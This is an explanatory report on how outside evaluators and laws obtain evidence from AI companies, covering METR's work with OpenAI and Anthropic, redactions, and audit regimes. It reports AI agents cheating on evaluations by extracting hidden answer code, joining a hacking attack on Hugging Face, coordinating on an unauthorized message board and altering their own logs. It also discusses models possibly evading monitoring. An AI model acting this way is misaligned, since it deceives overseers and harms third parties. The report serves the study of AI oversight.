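METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships had influenced this offer and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Dropping a claim that one cannot defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons deprives readers of more, since a study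 of four competitors could have shown which of them monitored its AI agents best.

METR's assurance about redactions was also limited, because METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it described as subjective. It left out some interesting supporting details without saying where. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

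### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

A company can also limit an evaluator by choosing the question. In 2025, OpenAI planned to let anyone download its model gpt-oss-120b, and it asked METR to review its tests of whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous uses. OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, improved its testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR (2025) described this scope as intentionally narrow. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

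The deadline was practical for a company about to release a product, and a narrow review can still improve a test. But the review would have excluded a flaw that took two months to fix, however serious.

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it later used to help read transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight (METR, 2026).

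The evaluation also showed how much can depend on what lies behind a score. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts:

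| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Because it had run the tests itself and could read the model's raw reasoning, it could still report all three and explain why they differed. If OpenAI had run the tests and given METR only a final score, METR could not have told which treatment produced it.

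METR found it encouraging that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's bad behavior. If a later model seems to behave much better, it might really be better, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR concluded that an evaluator cannot determine which is true by testing a model before release, because telling them apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, with results published in March 2026, and employees of METR and Redwood did the same with OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents that October. METR reported that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company that lets outsiders attack its systems can't easily select the results in advance, but it still decides which systems they may attack.

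### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most detailed look inside an AI company so far ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

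The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted METR's list of what it could see. Anthropic gave it:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- historical data on the computing power, efficiency and data used in training;
- staff numbers, and records of who had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys about how much AI helped;
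- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a broad set of subjects agreed in advance that excluded especially sensitive ones.

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. It also assigned two researchers to work closely with METR, which believed they knew more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at the company. The researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data and commenting on METR's work. An outsider could hardly interpret such records without help from people who understood them, but their help also gave company staff a large part in selecting and explaining the evidence.

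METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone.

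METR's main measure for the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, but in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reported. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

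METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter investigation would have ended on one of those earlier views.

### What the unreleased models added

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration in its system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not yet released. According to The Indian Express, these included three that had finished training between July and October.

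An invented example shows how leaving out recent models can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. Over the next nine months they gain at a rate of 17 points a year, and over the following three months at a rate of 25. The total for the twelve months is

0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 25 = 19 points,

or 1.9 times the old rate. If the company has not released the models from the last three months, outsiders see a rate of only 17 points a year, or 1.7 times the old one. Outsiders always see progress with a delay, but the delay misleads them more when progress is speeding up.

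The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 could be partly chance, since METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models may matter more for the shape of the trend, because the newer internal models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. As thezvi pointed out, someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

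METR's estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure might be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models had been too low, or because Anthropic tailors its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also noted that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement in less tidy work, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. The direction of the change is much better supported than its exact size.

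### A caveat that the public did not see

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets their wording side by side. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

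The public statement matched the central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the company's doubt. Readers could reasonably have taken it to mean that Anthropic was well short of a doubling. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

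METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold by then. Without the private version, METR could have questioned Anthropic's estimate but could not have known that Anthropic also had doubts about it.

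### Should Anthropic have redacted the evidence?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its detailed description of the access it had, though a summary of that access remains. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

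Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was investigating. He said Anthropic was still weighing this tradeoff.

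The argument has merit, because if a training method had doubled the pace of progress, publishing it could lead several competitors to adopt it within months. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. If Anthropic had wanted only good publicity, it could have resisted that conclusion and redacted far less of the evidence.

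The commercial and safety reasons for redaction apply to the same facts, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. The safety reason is weaker for some facts than for others. A description of a new training method could help a competitor directly. It is less obvious how a competitor would benefit from knowing which kinds of records METR had examined, unless the list revealed what Anthropic was working on. METR noted that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid.

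*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, had made the opposing case six weeks earlier. Cotra thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets independent scientists reach their own conclusions, lets other companies copy safety methods that work, and exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company they evaluate.

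METR acknowledged that the November assessment fell short of this standard. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one answer. Because so much depended on judgment, readers had to rely on METR more than METR thought ideal.

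OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about safety or provide further evidence for them. Cotra also argues that AI companies' claims are still too vague to confirm or disprove, so evaluators should look for new evidence on the questions that matter. This needs a broader scope, because an evaluator who only checks a company's claims will not learn much about subjects the company has made no claims about.

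### Anthropic's agreement of October 2026

While METR was finishing its assessment, AI companies and evaluators were arguing about future contracts. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A few days later, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

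On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose any limits on their access and any redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement that met at least some of these conditions, as part of a system with three levels.

| | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Similar to an employee's |
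| Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Yes | No | No |
| Can dispute redactions in public | Subject to Anthropic's approval | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator | SecureBio | None named | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also gave up its right to block METR from publishing findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the redaction.

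Two accounts of the agreement differ on whether METR can see certain information. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarized a TechCrunch article, described the same three subjects as things METR might have to remove from its publications. The difference matters because METR needs to see a model's design to judge whether it is relevant to a risk, even if it can't describe the design publicly.

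METR's access at Anthropic lets the evaluator search for evidence itself. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's staff chose the transcripts and METR had to measure what they had left out. An embedded evaluator who can search the company's systems may find a relevant record without having to ask for it. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. This could help with the problem the FAA had with Boeing, where the people who understood the change to MCAS reported to a different part of the agency. METR's November assessment shows little about how well the new terms work, because the arrangement was only weeks old when the assessment was published and McCandlish described the two as separate.

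SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has much less freedom because it needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. SecureBio therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company while deciding how critical to be.

Anthropic has also been working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, and assess whether they act as intended. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty is a commercial business, so readers would also want to know who paid for its findings. Auditors of supplier factories, for example, reported fewer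 violations when the factory paid for the audit.

UA.News reports that OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators in a similar way. OpenAI's earlier terms with METR suggest which points matter most in such an agreement.

| METR's work | Company's power over publication | What METR could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | Its opinion of them, without revealing the contents |
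| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | No approval of the public report, but silent withdrawal beforehand | Those it judged highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's approval required | That OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions |
| Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | That they existed, and whether findings depended on them |
| Embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redaction in narrow categories only | What kind they were, and whether METR agreed |

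The evaluator's formal rights have grown unevenly. METR needed approval again in June, a few months after publishing the *Frontier Risk Report* project on freer terms. The November assessment had the broadest access to data and was very heavily redacted. A company may let an evaluator see more when it knows it can keep most of the details private, so wider publication rights could reduce access.

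### How much depends on goodwill

Anthropic compared METR's role with that of bank examiners, whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that the comparison works against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners whose methods draw on decades of experience. Krell argued that six people would receive as much information as employees do and would spend most of their time keeping up with it. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more positive, noting that companies rarely volunteer such access.

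Six people can't read everything at a large AI company, but they don't have to if they can choose what to examine. A small team with free access could learn more from 100 transcripts it picked at random than from 10,000 the company picked. The agreement would help less if the team spent its time on whatever documents the company found convenient to send.

The comparison with bank examiners also fails because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as experts pointed out to Reuters, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners. The Gujarat experiment showed how badly auditors can perform when the plants they audit choose and pay them. METR has removed part of this conflict by refusing payment and relying on donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is unlikely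 to depend on any one company for money.

METR depends on AI companies for access. An evaluator can replace a lost donor, but only Anthropic can supply its internal records. A company that dislikes a report can share less information next time, or invite a different evaluator, without breaking any promise. METR's open account of the compromises it made for the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that this pressure can affect even a well-funded evaluator that strongly wants to be independent.

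Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit how many outside evaluators they admit and what those evaluators can take away, because each evaluator that holds a company's secrets is another place from which someone could steal them. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Company laptops and office space reduce the risk because METR's staff can read sensitive records without copying them to METR's own systems, but this also means METR does much of its work on equipment that Anthropic controls.

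## What does the law require AI companies to show an overseer?

Anthropic chose to give METR employee-level access. Under the safety law in California, its home state, Anthropic could have admitted no outside evaluators, as long as its public reports disclosed how far outsiders had been involved. Of the five regimes in the table, only the European Union's was both in force in early December 2026 and able to require a company to hand over raw evaluation data.

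| Regime | Status | Who may demand information | Raw evaluation data | Outside auditor | Penalty for an omission or false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody, beyond set reports | Not covered | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | A state office, through set reports | Not covered | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
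| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission's AI Office | Covered if the Office asks | Expected by a voluntary code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if higher |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committees | Auditors, and federal officials for audit material | Covered for auditors | Required | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody | Not mentioned | Promised | None |

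Illinois has also legislated for safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### California asks for summaries

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer of such a model with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The law's text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives no agency a right to the transcripts behind a summary.

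A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. This ban probably covers some omissions, since leaving something out can make a statement misleading. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an omission can be penalized only after someone discovers it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of yearly sales for a company with $10 billion in sales.

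Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original text for five years. These rules do not apply to details that a company leaves out of its summaries.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

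New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach

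California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
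- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt. Goyal and colleagues write that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law defines what must be reported narrowly.

The deception category comes closest to fitting. The agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and some altered their own logs. The exception for tests might not apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception. But the behavior would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the company makes that judgment first. If it decides not to report, the state may never learn that the company considered reporting.

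The legislature amended the bill to narrow the definition of an incident, limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This spares companies from reporting every malfunction, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn the state before anyone gets hurt.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must warn the company that it can be fined for an incomplete, incorrect or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient,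 Article 92 lets the Office or independent experts it appoints evaluate the model, and the Office can demand access to the model, including its source code.

A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how companies can meet the act's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few. If 3 percent of the transcripts showed a serious problem, the chance that at least one of the five would show it is

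1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14.

The Office can ask for more samples, and it would have grounds to do so if it saw something odd in the first five. But the company decides which evaluations are relevant and draws the samples.

The act requires companies to evaluate very capable models but does not expressly say that an outsider must do it, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has described outside testing of these models as an obligation under the act. The Code does expressly require an outside evaluator, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

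The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents became the first test of these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information. On November 6, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as required but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. The companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and the power to demand records helps little when a company does not know which records matter.

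Some legal experts also say that the act doesn't cover these incidents, because it applies only to models already on the market, not to models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Office could demand the records only after an escape, and would have no right to the earlier tests that might have predicted it.

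Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' answers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, so a company with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

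### A working model: yearly audits of online platforms

The EU already requires yearly independent audits of another group of technology companies, the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the Digital Services Act, these companies must pay for an audit of whether they meet their obligations, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to the public.

Article 37 requires a platform to give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer the auditor's questions. The platform may not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must identify in the report anything it could not check and explain why. The platform can remove confidential material from the public version, but it must send the Commission the complete report and its reasons for each removal.

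An auditor working under these rules can disclose a gap to the regulator without the company's permission, a freedom METR had to negotiate for.

These audits share weaknesses with those in Gujarat and at Facebook. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, although the act bans fees that depend on the result and limits how long an auditor can serve the same platform. Because the act sets no numerical standard for how much a platform must reduce a risk, the auditor starts partly from the platform's own account of its controls and how it measures them, much as PwC started from Facebook's description of its privacy program.

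### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would bring a similar system to American AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Congress has not passed it.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of every developer that has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six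 months.

Both kinds of overseer would get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted material. Several other provisions deal directly with omissions:

- The verifier must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information.
- The verifier's lead partner must certify that the report leaves out nothing material.
- The government receives the verifier's report at the same time as the company.
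- Officials can challenge a redaction in the public version, and the Commerce Department must rule on it within 30 days.
- A developer may not knowingly "convey a false impression" in the report it publishes with a new model.

Simultaneous delivery would have made it harder for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi to turn a warning into an assurance, but a client could still press for changes to an earlier draft. The bill's wording on false impressions might cover a statement like Anthropic's that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research, if the company made it in such a report knowing that readers would misunderstand it. But like California's law, the bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

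The bill also counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if it injures no one. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI found out four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and the deadline would not have made it find out sooner.

Some parts of the bill are weaker. Developers would choose and pay their auditors and verifiers. Verifiers could lose their license for poor work, but victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The victims would need clear and convincing evidence. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's 10²⁶ computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, those models could fall outside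 the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump, Elon Musk and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

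On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027 (White House statement, carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor could therefore start work before the standards exist. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), and it does not say which records they may see.

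A company's public promise of an independent audit may still have some legal effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did when Facebook broke its privacy promises. It could bring a similar case against a company that promises an audit and then withholds the evidence, though nobody has tested this.

### A letter, a subpoena and a lawsuit

Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about the three hacking incidents it had disclosed in July. Anthropic replied two weeks later. On September 2, Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not released the logs the members had requested and had not fully answered most of their questions (Casar, 2026).

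Casar asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that the set of runs was incomplete and that there had been a fourth incident. Casar also asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs could have been used to check the transcripts.

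Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the logs, which could contain details of the victims' systems or of methods for attacking them. But a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so the company did not have to justify each refusal to anyone who could overrule it. Casar could only set a new deadline and publish the complaint. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which is how the Senate obtained Barofsky's first report on Credit Suisse.

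In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, a source told Axios that the agency wanted documents about the incidents, safeguards and marketing, and planned to seek testimony from top executives. A company can object to a subpoena, but the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it, and knowingly destroying the documents can be a crime.

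A lawsuit gives a state similar powers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes ahead, the state can question employees under oath and demand internal documents, and a judge can punish OpenAI for failing to produce them. California may therefore obtain records that its AI safety law never required OpenAI to submit.

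Even under these powers, OpenAI can withhold privileged communications and ask the court to keep trade secrets from the public. Investigators have to describe what they want, and they usually start only after an incident has become known. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their incidents months before the subpoenas arrived.

### The case against broader duties

Companies object most often to the burden of regulation. Meta, OpenAI and Google have warned that state laws of any kind would overburden AI companies, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. States passed more than 100 AI laws in the year before SB 53, but most concerned consumer protection and bias, and none focused on catastrophic risk as SB 53 does. The companies the FRONTIER Act would cover have each spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it is hard to call the cost of an audit prohibitive for them.

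A better objection is that reporting duties overlap. A developer could soon have to report one incident to California, New York and the EU, under different deadlines and definitions, while its engineers were still trying to contain it. California's law partly solves this by allowing the state to let companies follow a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict. The FRONTIER Act would go further and stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies would then have one set of American rules, but there would be no state law to fall back on if the federal regulator enforced them poorly.

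Wider access also creates more opportunities for leaks. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training data or copy some of a model's abilities just by sending it questions, and an auditor with internal records could reveal far more. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require their yearly auditors to read records on site and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable, but an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to prove later what the company showed them.

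The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to do a fully reliable audit of an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports such audits and proposes four levels of assurance. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. A law that required audits now might therefore produce certificates that the public trusted too much, or a checklist that companies learned to satisfy.

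King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favors the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The verifiers could then update their methods as the science improves. But the Commerce Department would have to judge whether those methods were any good, and developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient verifier that kept its license.

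Immature auditing standards are a weaker reason to let companies discard evidence than to delay audits, because a company can keep its transcripts and a list of every test it ran before anyone agrees how to audit them. California's law requires companies to keep the information they redact from published documents, but it doesn't require them to keep the evaluation data behind those documents.

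## Which arrangements make an omission visible or costly?

A developer can leave some tests off the list it keeps. An overseer will notice only if another record of those tests exists, and the developer has little reason to worry unless it loses something when the overseer finds the gap.

### A second record of the same events

An auditor can find sales missing from a company's ledger by starting from its shipping documents. Starting from the ledger instead tests what the PCAOB calls "existence or occurrence", meaning whether the recorded sales took place. A firm that wants to look healthy is more likely to invent sales and hide debts than the reverse, so the auditor has to decide whether to test for missing or invented entries before drawing a sample.

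Much of what auditors read, such as a report of all unpaid invoices, comes from the company's own software. As a common control to help keep such a report complete, the software numbers every invoice in order and never reuses a number, so a deleted invoice leaves a gap in the sequence. Asking staff whether the report is complete is not enough on its own.

A second record is less useful if the firm can edit it before the monitor sees it. Companies often give auditors bank records and customers' orders in electronic form, which the auditors might treat as outside evidence. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, auditors must find out how the company received and stored such information, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over it (PCAOB, 2025).

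Auditors don't always do this work well. In the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, 17 percent of the deficiencies that US inspectors found in audits involved too little testing of whether such data were accurate and complete, or of the controls over them.

A register of drug trials, like the one that exposed the unpublished antidepressant studies, establishes how many trials there are before anyone knows the results. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, and it fails if a researcher registers a trial only after seeing early results, or never registers it. To catch an unregistered trial, an overseer would need another record, such as the approvals that hospital ethics committees give before a trial can begin.

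### Access to systems and sites

An overseer can also go to where the records are made. The US District Court for the District of Columbia gave an expert committee this power after Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and license its search results to them, and set up the five-person technical committee to monitor compliance.

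The federal government picks one member of the committee, a group of states led by Colorado picks another, and Google picks a third. A majority of those three then chooses the other two. Google pays for the committee but can't control it by withholding payment, because failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. If Google thinks a bill is unreasonable, it must put the disputed money in escrow and prove its case to the court.

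On reasonable notice, the committee can interview any Google employee and copy any document employees hold. It also has reasonable access to any system or building employees can use, and it can study Google's source code. If Google reported that competitors were getting search results as quickly as its other customers, for example, the committee could check the system itself.

In *Designing the Technical Committee*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit this kind of access for the success of a similar committee in the Microsoft antitrust case two decades ago. That committee had a presence in Microsoft's offices, interviewed employees, read source code and tested products. Two of the report's contributors work for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company, so they may have a commercial interest in strong oversight of Google. But the report's main warning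 is plausible. Google could formally comply with a design that works badly, for instance by sharing data too late for competitors to use. The documents about such a system could all be complete and accurate, so the committee would have to measure how well the system works.

Competitors may be able to tell the committee about problems that Google's records don't show. Google asked to see all the third-party material that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) limited Google to non-duplicative material that the committee had relied on, because the judge thought broader access could deter competitors from speaking fully. Google can still ask for more.

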